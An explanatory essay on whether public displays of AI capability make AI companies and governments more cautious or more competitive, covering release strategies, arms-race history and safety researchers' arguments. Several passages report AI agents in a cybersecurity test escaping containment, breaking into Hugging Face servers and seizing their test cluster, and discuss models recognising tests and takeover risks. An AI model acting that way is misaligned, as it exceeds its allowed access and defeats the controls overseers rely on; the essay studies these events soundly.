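# Whether showing powerful AI to the public makes companies more cautious or more competitive

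## What counts as showing a capability, and as caution or competition?

AI companies regularly show the public that their systems can do something new by launching products, publishing results, entering contests, and sometimes announcing a system without releasing it. People who work on AI policy disagree about how these displays affect those who see them. Seeing a powerful system may make companies and governments more careful, but it may also show rivals what they lack and make them hurry to build it. Both reactions occur, often to the same event, so the question is which one is stronger and when.

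*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios news article that drew on more than two dozen sources, described a debate in November 2026 inside Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American AI companies. Both had models far more powerful than anything they had released, and many employees no longer believed that the companies could release them safely. The options under debate included keeping the best models for internal use and stopping the training of new ones. But outsiders already had some idea of what the models could do, because an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's model, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

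A company with a powerful model can release it, announce it but hold it back, or say nothing. If the company releases the model, rivals can test it for themselves. If it only announces the model, rivals learn that such a model is possible and that someone is ahead of them. If it says nothing, rivals learn nothing unless an employee leaks, but governments and the public can't prepare.

### Demonstrations of capability and of failure

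A *capability demonstration* is any event that lets outsiders learn what an AI system can do. The most important ones involve a *frontier model*, which is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use "frontier" in roughly this sense in the *International AI Safety Report*. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no threshold of size or computing power and treats the boundary as moving. A model can therefore stop being a frontier model once a rival shows something better.

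People can know about an AI system without having access to it. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, lists openness about capabilities separately from openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques and goals. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, ranks access on six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and notes that a fully closed system may or may not be publicly announced. Google's image generator Imagen was fully closed but publicly known. Solaiman adds that a company can cherry-pick what it shows of a closed system, so the audience may learn little about how well the system works in general. A mathematical proof is better evidence than a set of chosen pictures, because mathematicians can check it without access to the model.

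Companies often present two arrangements between closed and open as careful. *Staged release* means publishing a system in steps, with pauses to watch for harm, as OpenAI did over nine months in 2019 with its language model GPT-2. The pauses only help if the developer keeps control in the meantime. Solaiman gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Its maker first offered it on hosted servers and planned to publish the model itself later, but somebody leaked it after 12 days. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a few selected customers on the provider's own servers, where the provider can still update or withdraw every copy.

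*Restricted release* means giving only chosen users access to a system while telling the public it exists. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, no major developer had judged a system too dangerous for the public since GPT-2. The chosen users can include competitors. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Google, which sells rival models, as a launch partner.

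An *open-weight model* is near the other end of the scale. Anyone can download and run its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses that a company can open a closed model later but cannot take back the weights once it has released them. A rival gets both the knowledge and the working system from an open-weight release.

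A *failure demonstration* is an event that shows an AI system doing harm or acting against its developer's intentions, in a test or in the world. Failure and capability demonstrations are defined separately, but the events that people call "wake-up calls" tend to contain both. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. The failure of the controls is a reason for caution. But the models also broke into a real company's servers without being told to, which showed anyone who wants an AI system for hacking that such systems exist.

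People can draw different lessons from seeing what AI can do. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay by advocates of a halt to frontier development, describes the conditions under which an alarming event leads to restraint. Among other things, people must notice the event, blame AI for it, and respond with hostility to further development rather than enthusiasm. The last condition can easily go unmet. If software written by AI let one drone defeat ten, the essay suggests, armed forces might see an opportunity and invest more. After a cyberattack with AI, the most likely response is to buy AI for defence. Because an event can frighten everybody and still speed up development, calling it a wake-up call assumes the reaction one is trying to measure.

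### Who is watching

The audiences that matter are the company itself, rival companies, investors, governments and the public. The company's staff usually see a capability first and, as Mills found, may be more alarmed than anyone outside.

These audiences can react to the same event in opposite ways. In the first week of February 2026, Anthropic had just released an automation tool and a product for legal work. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils New AI Model As OpenAI Rivalry Heats Up* reports that these releases contributed to a broad selloff in software stocks, because investors feared that AI models would replace ordinary business applications. Investors in AI were more optimistic, and Anthropic was reportedly planning a share sale for its staff that would value the company at about $350 billion. When Anthropic then released a new model, OpenAI launched its own business platform the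 same day.

A government's reaction can also vary by official and by month, so a claim that "the government" reacted with caution to AI in 2026 needs to specify both. In June 2026 OpenAI gave its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners because the US government had asked it to delay the wider release, reportedly over cybersecurity, according to Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Less than three months later the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown, and The Straits Times reports that President Trump dismissed such warnings as "hoaxes".

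### Signs of caution and signs of competition

A company shows caution when it accepts a delay or limit that it could have avoided. It can delay training. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had put off pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, for a recent model to allow for more security. A company can also delay a release or restrict access. According to Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Launch Advanced AI; Astra Sparks Monitoring Concerns* (2026), OpenAI did both with its Astra model in September 2026, holding back parts of the release for several weeks to build stronger protections and limiting the most advanced cybersecurity features to vetted users. A company can also move staff and computing power from making models stronger to making them safer. Governments show caution mainly by passing binding rules.

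Signs of competition include new spending on chips and researchers, launches that come earlier than planned, shorter testing, weaker safeguards, and executives who talk about winning. The clearest example from early 2026 is Anthropic's February rewrite of part of its *safety framework*, a company's published rules on which safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025, and describe most such risk management as voluntary. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) quotes Anthropic's new text, in which the company promises to delay dangerous development "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Under that wording, a rival can end the promise by demonstrating an equally good model, because Anthropic would no longer have a lead.

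Many acts fit both descriptions. Restricted access alone is weak evidence of caution, because a company that withholds a model may be worried about harm or may lack the computing power to serve it. *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, iPress's Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, mentions limited computing power as a motive in Anthropic's case, along with making the model harder for Chinese companies to copy by training their own systems on its answers. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, expected computing limits, economics, competitive advantage and safety all to play a part in keeping the best models private.

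Who decided on a limit also matters. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so the limit is stronger evidence of the government's worries than of OpenAI's.

### Words and costly acts

Statements are the easiest evidence to find and the least reliable. *Decoding Intentions*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), offers a way to sort them, using the idea of a costly signal from the study of international relations. A costly signal is a statement or action whose sender would lose money, reputation or political support by backing down.

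CSET distinguishes four ways the cost can arise. A company ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. A safety framework does this as long as customers, staff or regulators care whether the company follows it. A company sinks costs when it spends money at the outset, for instance on testing facilities. Installment costs come later, as when a company submits its systems to ongoing verification. Reducible costs come up front, but the company may earn them back, for example if research that makes a model easier to interpret leads to a better product.

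The scheme is helpful, though it can be hard to predict how much a gesture will hurt a company. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks. Despite these apparent losses, Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days, Axios reports.

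In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for caution while their companies kept competing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities so that safety work can keep up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Days later, on September 22, the two companies released new, cheaper models within hours of each other. The appeals still count as some evidence of caution, because such talk can lower a company's own value. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* notes that AI stocks fell that month after the calls for a slowdown. Altman also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares to the public.

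### The problem of cause and effect

If a company becomes more careful in the months after a striking demonstration, the demonstration may have caused the change, or the company may have been about to make it anyway. Nobody can rerun the same year without the release, and no company can serve as a control because the few frontier companies all watch one another.

Several causes can also act at once. In the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, Connor Martin names Amodei's essay as the immediate cause of the September alarm, then lists three things behind the wider shift in opinion: the Hugging Face break-in, an Anthropic report on users who had tried to get help with research relevant to biological weapons, and the slow accumulation of scientists' warnings and people's own experience with AI. The break-in was a failure demonstration, the report concerned misuse by people, and everyday use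 is closer to a capability demonstration. The list is plausible, but it doesn't show how much each item contributed. A former Anthropic researcher had also published a widely read warning the week before.

Researchers also can't study cases in which a company finds a dangerous capability and says nothing, so the known cases come disproportionately from companies that wanted public attention.

Reactions also fade. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* compares the public to a slowly boiled frog, since people get used to each new step and no single moment stands out. A measure of alarm taken in the first week may be useless by the third month.

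The question can still be studied, but a case needs several kinds of evidence that point the same way. Four checks are the most useful.

To count as a response to a demonstration, a change in behaviour must first come after it, with a plausible delay. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all announced models or updates on September 2, 2026. This looks like a race and may well be one, but a frontier model takes months to prepare, so none of them can have built its model in response to the others' announcements that day. At most, they adjusted a date or a price. Changes in what companies build should appear months after a demonstration, though changes in what they say can appear overnight.

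Companies' own accounts of their motives are also evidence. A memo that names a rival's product is better evidence than an outsider's guess, and private remarks are usually more reliable than press releases. All such statements warrant some skepticism. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre observes in Scientific American that organisations rarely suffer commercially for predicting calamity, and a company that sells protection has an incentive to describe the threat in strong terms.

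One way to judge whether a company is being cautious is to look at what it gave up. A company that delays a finished product loses sales and perhaps its lead, but it loses very little if it could not have served the product to customers anyway. The same test applies to competition, where a company often gives up a safeguard or some weeks of testing, but may give up nothing by boasting about winning.

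The last check is how long the change lasted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic opened a Mythos-class model to general users in June 2026, less than three months after withholding the first one. The public version had safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions, and the usual argument for withholding a model is that it gives the company time to build such safeguards, so the short delay doesn't necessarily show that caution wore off. Interpreting a delay's length also requires knowing what the company did during it and whether a rival caught up before it ended.

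## Why would seeing a capability make others want it?

Someone who sees a new AI capability may learn that it is worth having, that people can build it, or that a rival already has it. Any of these can push a company or a government to compete, but some have much less effect once everyone in a field is trying to build the same thing.

### Attention and proof of possibility

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues ways that true information can cause harm. One is the *attention hazard*, the risk that pointing to a dangerous possibility leads others to pursue it. This can happen even if the possibility is public knowledge, because an attacker has many methods to choose from and needs to find a good one. In Bostrom's example, a government that talks mostly about defending itself against viruses signals to its enemies that viral weapons are more promising than explosives or chemicals.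 Secrecy can have the same effect, since an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. This is a problem for restricted release, because everyone knows that the company is holding something back.

People in AI may not have needed a public demonstration to get the idea of building a chatbot. Before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, some of its staff were already building a "super-assistant" and its co-founder John Schulman was working on a chat interface, according to a Reuters report that Daily Sabah carried in June 2026. Anthropic had a chatbot too, so the idea was not new to either company. The attention ChatGPT received mattered more to people further from this work, including the large technology companies whose product plans it disrupted.

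Keeping quiet may not help for long either. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) recounts how the physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. Scientists in Germany were still the first to split a heavy atom.

A demonstration can also give *proof of possibility*, the knowledge that something can be done, which helps imitators even when the method is secret. Bostrom gives the example of the nuclear bomb. A government that knows a bomb works is more likely to start a programme, and to succeed, than one that suspects a bomb may be impossible.

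Proof that a project can work changes a company's decision only if the company had serious doubts. Suppose a research project costs $1 billion and would earn $3 billion if it succeeded. A company that puts the chance of success at one in five expects to earn $600 million, so it turns the project down. Then a rival succeeds. The company now puts its own chance at three in five, expects to earn $1.8 billion, and goes ahead, although nobody has told it the method. If it had put the chance at one in two from the start, it would have expected to earn $1.5 billion and gone ahead without seeing the rival succeed.

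The leading AI companies have had fewer such doubts since about 2019, when several of Anthropic's future founders worked out "scaling laws", which describe how models improve predictably with more computing power and data. A company that believes in these laws expects the next capability before anyone demonstrates it. Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic's new AI model?* similarly assumes that rivals would sooner or later build models that hack as well as the one Anthropic withheld in April 2026. If so, rivals learned little from Anthropic's announcement about whether such a model was possible.

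Anthropic and OpenAI had both long wanted to build very capable AI, but each may still have learned from the other's success where to put its effort. According to Reuters' sources, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved researchers onto reasoning models around late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. These models work through a problem in steps before answering. A year later, Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code, its programming tool, and OpenAI has since put more resources into its own tool, Codex.

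Even a fake demonstration can make others want a capability. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) cites Missy Cummings, an AI expert, who argues that AI advances are fairly easy to fake. Other countries may then spend heavily trying to match a capability that nobody has.

### News of a rival's position

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes an early policy meant to avoid setting off competition. The company generally didn't publish research that makes models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress. It also aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", even when it published nothing. It trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2023 it had begun to release Claude, reasoning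 that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, so demonstrating it would do less harm.

Amodei has since given two reasons for the delay. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public interview, he said that the delay lasted roughly six months and that Anthropic was unsure how safe the model was and whether it wanted to "kick off a race". NDTV reports that he also cited the fear of an arms race on a podcast. All these accounts date from after ChatGPT's success, and a story of costly restraint is good for Anthropic's reputation. But the restraint does seem to have been costly, as Time's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that it probably lost the company billions of dollars.

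Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot didn't prevent the race, and may have helped start it. Reuters' sources say that rumours of the chatbot reached OpenAI in mid-November 2022, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to get a competing product ready as fast as possible. ChatGPT came out two weeks later. Altman may not have known that Anthropic was holding its chatbot back on purpose. A rumour like this can be worse than silence or a release, because competitors learn that they may be behind but not how much time they have.

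OpenAI officials had at one point considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, together with GPT-4. If they would otherwise have kept to that date, the rumour brought a public chatbot forward by three or four months. That is a real effect, but a small one compared with the claim that Anthropic could have prevented the race by keeping Claude secret. The account also relies on a few anonymous people's memories of events from more than three years earlier. Amodei told Time that withholding Claude was probably right but "not totally clear-cut".

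The policy changed as the company grew. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3, which was by some measures the most capable AI system then available to the public. Anthropic hadn't promised in its 2023 statement to stay behind its rivals, but it could no longer defend a release by saying the public had already seen something similar.

### Investors and customers

A release also brings in money. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues note in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that AI companies have commercial reasons to publish papers and release models, since both attract investment and talented researchers. Investors who can't judge a technical paper can see that millions of people are using a product. The money pays for more computing power and staff, and it may draw in new companies.

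Wasil and colleagues worry most about a crowded field, such as one with twenty companies all within three months of the leader. The race is then more intense, and every company sees that it is, so the careful ones feel pressure to cut back on safety. When they do, the average company becomes less careful, and the pressure on the rest grows. Demonstrations add to this pressure by attracting new entrants and reminding everyone how close the others are.

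Anthropic has similarly warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The warning appears in its share-listing documents of October 2026, as quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary by Tech Trenches. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, had given a similar reason for the February rewrite of its safety framework. He said that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

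Investors don't always punish a delay, though. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning in late November 2026 when newspapers reported that it had postponed training its next model. But an index provider was adding the stock to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the delay. Companies can also copy caution from one another. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, which is what Amodei means by a "race to the top".

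Withholding has drawbacks, as Wasil and colleagues acknowledge. Outside researchers can't look for flaws in a model they can't use, and the public waits longer for any benefits. They lean towards secrecy mainly because they expect it to reduce accidents, misuse and racing, but they add that a company can publish later and can't take back what it has published. That last point is a good argument for waiting a few weeks when in doubt, but a weaker one for waiting a year, because by then a rival may have shown the same thing.

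### Governments and the fear of a decisive advantage

Governments may worry more about being dominated by another country than about money. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the argument that the United States should race to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. Supporters of such a race believe that the first country to build it will gain a decisive military advantage. In November 2024 a commission that reports to the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A government that thinks this way will treat any sign of a foreign breakthrough as a threat to its survival.

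Katzke and Futerman point out that AI would give one country a decisive military advantage only under two conditions. It would have to increase military power suddenly, because other countries could keep up with gradual progress. It would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, so that even a nuclear power could no longer credibly threaten to strike back. A better chatbot does neither, but officials may still take it as evidence that a system that does both is coming.

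Bostrom considers a country that is ahead of its enemies but can keep only about one generation of weapons secret from them. If it develops new generations faster, its enemies learn about them faster too, so both sides end up with deadlier weapons and the gap stays the same. The leading country may therefore do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead.

Holden Karnofsky's *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, published on his blog Cold Takes in January 2023, describes how a warning about AI can turn into an argument for building it. He imagines someone trying to convince a friend that AI is risky. The friend won't care that building AI hastily could be dangerous until they believe it could soon be extremely powerful. But the power is easier to understand than the danger, so the friend takes in only the part about power and rushes to make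 sure that the right people or countries build powerful AI first.

Karnofsky contrasts a "competition" frame, in which what matters is who builds powerful AI, with a "caution" frame, in which everybody may lose if they rush. He is especially worried about national security officials, whom he sees as preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries. Even warning that AI is dangerous can backfire, because people tend to assume that dangerous things are powerful. He thinks it is safer to explain that AI could harm the people who build it, which gives them a reason not to rush.

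He says he has seen this happen in several significant cases but doesn't describe them, so the claim is hard to check. He doesn't conclude that people should keep quiet. He thinks that without any warnings, the world might have had more time before dangerous AI arrived, but hardly anyone would have been working on the risks. Still, his worry applies especially to capability demonstrations, because they show people the power directly while someone else has to explain the danger.

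### Races against absent rivals

If knowledge of a rival's progress makes people compete, ignorance might seem safer. Belfield gives two well-known cases in which ignorance made things worse.

The scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would get one first. But Hitler decided against a full-scale programme in June 1942. His advisers thought a bomb would take three or four years, which was too late for the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The American project went ahead and at its peak took up 0.4% of US GDP. Belfield thinks the project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade.

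In the late 1950s, American experts believed in a "missile gap", with the Soviet Union ahead of the United States. The Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his country was turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by about 1960, and thousands later in the decade. In 1961, a new intelligence estimate put the number at four, when the United States had about forty.

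German scientists really had split the atom, and Sputnik really was in orbit, but people had to guess how large the programmes behind these achievements were. They guessed too high, and secrecy kept them from discovering their mistake. The same could easily happen with AI, because people can learn little from an impressive result about how many similar systems a company can run or how soon it will have a better one.

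Belfield adds that in the 1970s the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because it wrongly assumed that the Americans were secretly doing the same. President Nixon had shut the American programme down. A reader of the essay mentions a claim that Japan started its own programme before the Second World War after Westerners wrote about the danger of germ warfare and the need to ban it. If the claim is true, it closely fits Bostrom's idea of an attention hazard.

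Belfield admits that he chose these stories as warnings and didn't set out to find which error is more common, so they don't show that people usually overestimate their rivals. American officials underestimated the Soviet Union, expecting it to need a decade to build an atomic bomb. It tested one in 1949, four years after the war. Another reader objects that the fears look foolish only in hindsight, and that it was reasonable not to bet on Hitler failing to build a bomb. Belfield largely agrees, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, a later version of his argument, calls the scientists "surely right" to push for the project in 1942, given what they knew.

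Better information might have prevented these races, but it did little to stop them once they had started. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after learning in late 1944 that there was no German bomb programme to deter, and Belfield notes that no other scientist resigned for that reason. The United States didn't slow its missile programme after the 1961 estimate either. By then each project had its own staff, money and supporters. So openness probably has to come early if it is going to slow a race.

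### Being in a race and having reason to race

How people react to seeing a capability is a separate question from whether they are right to react that way. Some writers think that racing to build superintelligence makes no sense even for a selfish racer.

Katzke and Futerman assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. They argue that if China knows an American system could leave it unable to defend itself, it has reason to attack or sabotage the project before it is finished. The United States could avoid this only if China didn't understand the stakes, which contradicts the assumption; if the project stayed secret, which is unlikely at such a size; or if China expected to win, in which case the United States might well lose.

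The assumptions also imply dangers for the winning country. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be a mortal threat to its makers if they lost control of it, and a race leaves less time to prevent that. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have so much power that democracy might not survive.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side's first choice is for both to hold back, and each will race only if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. On this view, a demonstration is dangerous mainly because of what it suggests about the other side's plans, and a reliable way to check that nobody is racing could reassure both sides.

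This is a strong reply to anyone who wants superintelligence for its military power. It is a much weaker reply to companies, which can make a lot of money from a model that gives nobody a decisive advantage. Hopes for verification also depend on a superintelligence project looking very different from civilian AI. That is harder to believe now that companies sell their frontier models to the public and use them to help build the next ones.

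Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, wrote in Time in 2023 that one side can at least win an ordinary arms race, whereas the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. She compared the AI race to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint because somebody less careful might sprint first. Grace added that investors and researchers may gain a lot from beating a rival company, while for most other people it makes little difference who wins.

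Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes what people are doing from what it is in their interest to do. Chess champions may be determinedly playing chess, but if all the prizes are for checkers, they have misunderstood the tournament. Similarly, companies can race to build AI even if their situation doesn't reward speed. This matters because people use the race to justify risking other people's lives and not trying to reach an agreement. Both justifications work only if going fast is the best selfish strategy.

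Grace's point doesn't weaken the mechanisms as predictions, since people who wrongly believe they must race will still race. But it does limit what they can reasonably infer from a demonstration. Grace imagines several cities, each hauling a wooden horse through its own gates for fear that its enemies will get the treasure first. A capability demonstration shows a city that its neighbour has a very large horse, but not whether the horse contains treasure or soldiers.

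## Why would seeing a capability make people more careful?

People rarely take precautions against an ability they don't think a system has. Paul Christiano has made the most detailed case for openness based on this idea. He helped invent the technique of training chatbots with human feedback, and in 2023 he ran the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluations team tested what language models could do. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) argued that publishing such tests makes the world safer even if impressive results attract investment. He was replying to some people who feared an AI takeover and thought the added investment made publishing harmful.

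He had in mind test tasks, scores, descriptions of what models do well and badly, and some details about *agents*, systems in which a language model works through a task step by step. His list didn't include product launches or methods for training stronger models.

### Who learns what

Christiano's argument starts with developers. A company decides how well to guard a model partly based on how much harm a thief could do with it, so a company that underestimates the model will spend too little on security. It may also wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from real use, and then trust the results of a test that the model recognized as a test.

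He also expected governments to respond mainly to dangerous capabilities they could see, unless a serious accident came first. His example of such an accident was an AI system taking over a data centre. Something similar happened in 2026, when OpenAI's agents also took over the computer cluster running their test during the Hugging Face break-in, according to Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Governments can now react to failures as well as capabilities, so it is harder to tell which of the two prompts them to act.

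Good test results also risk speeding up AI development. Christiano thought this effect was real but fairly small. The people most eager to build powerful AI were already pushing so hard that they were running short of chips, money and trained scientists, so slightly more enthusiasm would add little. They also worked with the models every day and had a good sense of what the models could do, so outsiders learn the most from a published result. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* supports this last point by calling the gap between what AI can do and how most people use it "immense".

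Christiano also doubts that new methods depend much on such reports. He recalls that within two months of OpenAI releasing its language model GPT-3 in 2020, several people had independently found that the model did better when it reasoned step by step.

But outsiders include investors and large companies like those whose plans ChatGPT disrupted, as well as regulators. Christiano's argument works best for a technical report that officials read and investors ignore, and less well for a product everyone is talking about.

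### The price of a lost day

Christiano also thought that speeding up AI now would slow it down later, because early investment uses up the easy gains. If AI companies buy every available chip this year, they can train bigger models next year. To make the models bigger again, they need the manufacturer TSMC to produce more chips, and after that to build new factories.

Suppose that publishing some results about agents speeds up AI progress by one day. Christiano guessed that progress would later slow by about half a day in return. He also guessed that a day when AI is very powerful is worth about two days now, because researchers will have more relevant systems to study and governments will be paying more attention. The world then loses one day and later gets back half a day that is worth twice as much, so the net cost is zero:

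−1 + (0.5 × 2) = 0

If progress doesn't slow later, the world loses the day, and the result is −1. Christiano was sympathetic to estimates of 0 to 0.9 days for the later slowdown, which give results from −1 to +0.8. Whether the acceleration does harm therefore depends on a quantity nobody has measured. He mentions that others assert the opposite, that faster progress now builds momentum and makes later progress even faster.

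Christiano's half-day estimate is also specific to agents, which he thought had received little investment compared with larger models. He notes that the later slowdown must average zero across all kinds of progress, because speeding everything up by a day brings powerful AI exactly one day closer. For more and better chips he puts the figure well below zero, meaning that a day gained now leads to further acceleration later. So on his assumptions, a demonstration that leads investors to fund new chip factories brings powerful AI closer by much more than a paper about agents does.

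As a "wild guess", he put the benefits of sharing information about capabilities at 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration. This ratio doesn't follow from the sum above, since zero harm would make it infinite. He still thought that extra investment was somewhat harmful, and he had the impression that a realistic improvement in people's understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. He doesn't say how much the ratio depends on the half day. If the later slowdown halves the harm in his estimate, then without the slowdown the benefits would still be 2.5 to 5 times the harm. Anyone rejecting his conclusion therefore probably has to dispute the benefits too.

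Christiano has become much more worried since then. Later in 2023, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described Christiano's timelines as relatively modest, with a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030. In November 2026, by then a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He thought the odds would be about even if companies built AI as fast as they could, though he stressed that any such number is subjective.

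The events of those three years weaken one of his premises. He had expected early investment to slow later progress. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) reports that he now sees data consistent with the pace of AI progress roughly doubling in 6 to 12 months. Progress might have been even faster without the early spending, and nobody can check. But AI systems now do part of the research, so earlier gains can speed up later ones, which seems closer to momentum than to the slowdown he expected.

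Christiano's own change of mind supports the premise that a display of ability can alarm somebody who already knows the field well, even without an accident. In October 2026, AI systems solved so many mathematical problems that he thought the month had brought more progress than the previous decade. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as saying that for many people this was "an extremely alarming warning shot". Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that within two months he raised his estimate of the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating, from 50% to about two thirds. However, he had already been worried for years, and the same results could have led an investor to buy shares.

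### What safety specialists thought in 2023

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, faced Christiano's question in practice in 2023, when it planned to fund better measurements of what language models could do. The programme officer in charge expected the work to bring superhuman AI closer but thought the benefits outweighed that harm. She worried about the *unilateralist's curse*, which arises when many people could each take a risky step alone. The most optimistic of them will probably take it, even if most of the others think it is a mistake.

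She therefore asked 47 fairly senior people who had worked full-time on reducing existential risk from AI for several years. Of the 30 who replied, 25 called the funding "Positive" or "Lean positive", leaving aside whether the money or effort could do more good elsewhere. One answered "Lean negative" and four had "No idea". The respondents were less confident than these totals suggest, since 11 of the 30 had at first felt torn.

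The survey has obvious weaknesses. The answers weren't anonymous, and the organiser chose the respondents, told them her own view, and had influence over funding in their field. She was married to Christiano, so his organisation couldn't apply for the grants. Even so, the result counts against the idea that people who worry about AI takeover generally want to keep capabilities quiet.

This support does not extend to all capability demonstrations. One supporter said it would be bad to spend $5 million training a frontier model to play many games, but probably good to fund smaller experiments. A respondent who answered "No idea" feared that tests would give people a false sense of security, and saw no workable plan for what to do once a test found something dangerous.

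### Gradual deployment

OpenAI has made a similar case for releasing the systems themselves. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, argues that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is generally smarter than humans, is better for the world than a sudden one. A gradual transition "gives people, policymakers, and institutions time to understand what's happening". They can try the systems, adapt the economy and pass regulations while the stakes are still fairly low. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* adds that people contribute more effectively to the debate when they have used the tools themselves.

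OpenAI calls this *iterative deployment* and explained the assumption behind it in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). The company used to picture AGI as a sudden jump. If that were true, weak systems would teach people little about strong ones, and a developer should treat today's systems with much more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI now expects a continuous series of improvements in which each system prepares people for the next, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It gives its initial decision to withhold GPT-2 as an example of the old approach. Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the post but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2.

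The argument is convenient for a company that earns money from every release, though it may still be right. More seriously, it works only if the public sees models close to the best ones, which was no longer true by November 2026. Someone who judged AI by the products on sale would have been badly out of date, and perhaps falsely reassured.

A release also speeds up the AI development that people are supposed to be adapting to. OpenAI acknowledged this in 2023, when it listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the dangers that could make it change its plans, but it didn't say how anyone would recognise when that point had come. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) went further and proposed an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when needed.

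### The case against secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used to think openness about AGI was bad because it would cause an intense race that somebody careless or power-hungry would win. He explains why he changed his mind in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025).

He estimated that companies typically announced a frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed, and he expected the gap to grow. The leaders of a company that had AGI would fear a public backlash, a government shutdown and rivals racing harder, and meanwhile they could use the system to build even stronger ones. Perhaps a few dozen people would then have to find out whether the AI was trustworthy, and an even smaller group would decide which warnings to take seriously. They would be in a hurry and have reasons to believe that everything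 was fine, so they would probably miss a dangerous flaw if the system was hiding one. Even without such a flaw, a tiny group would control the system and could use it to seize power.

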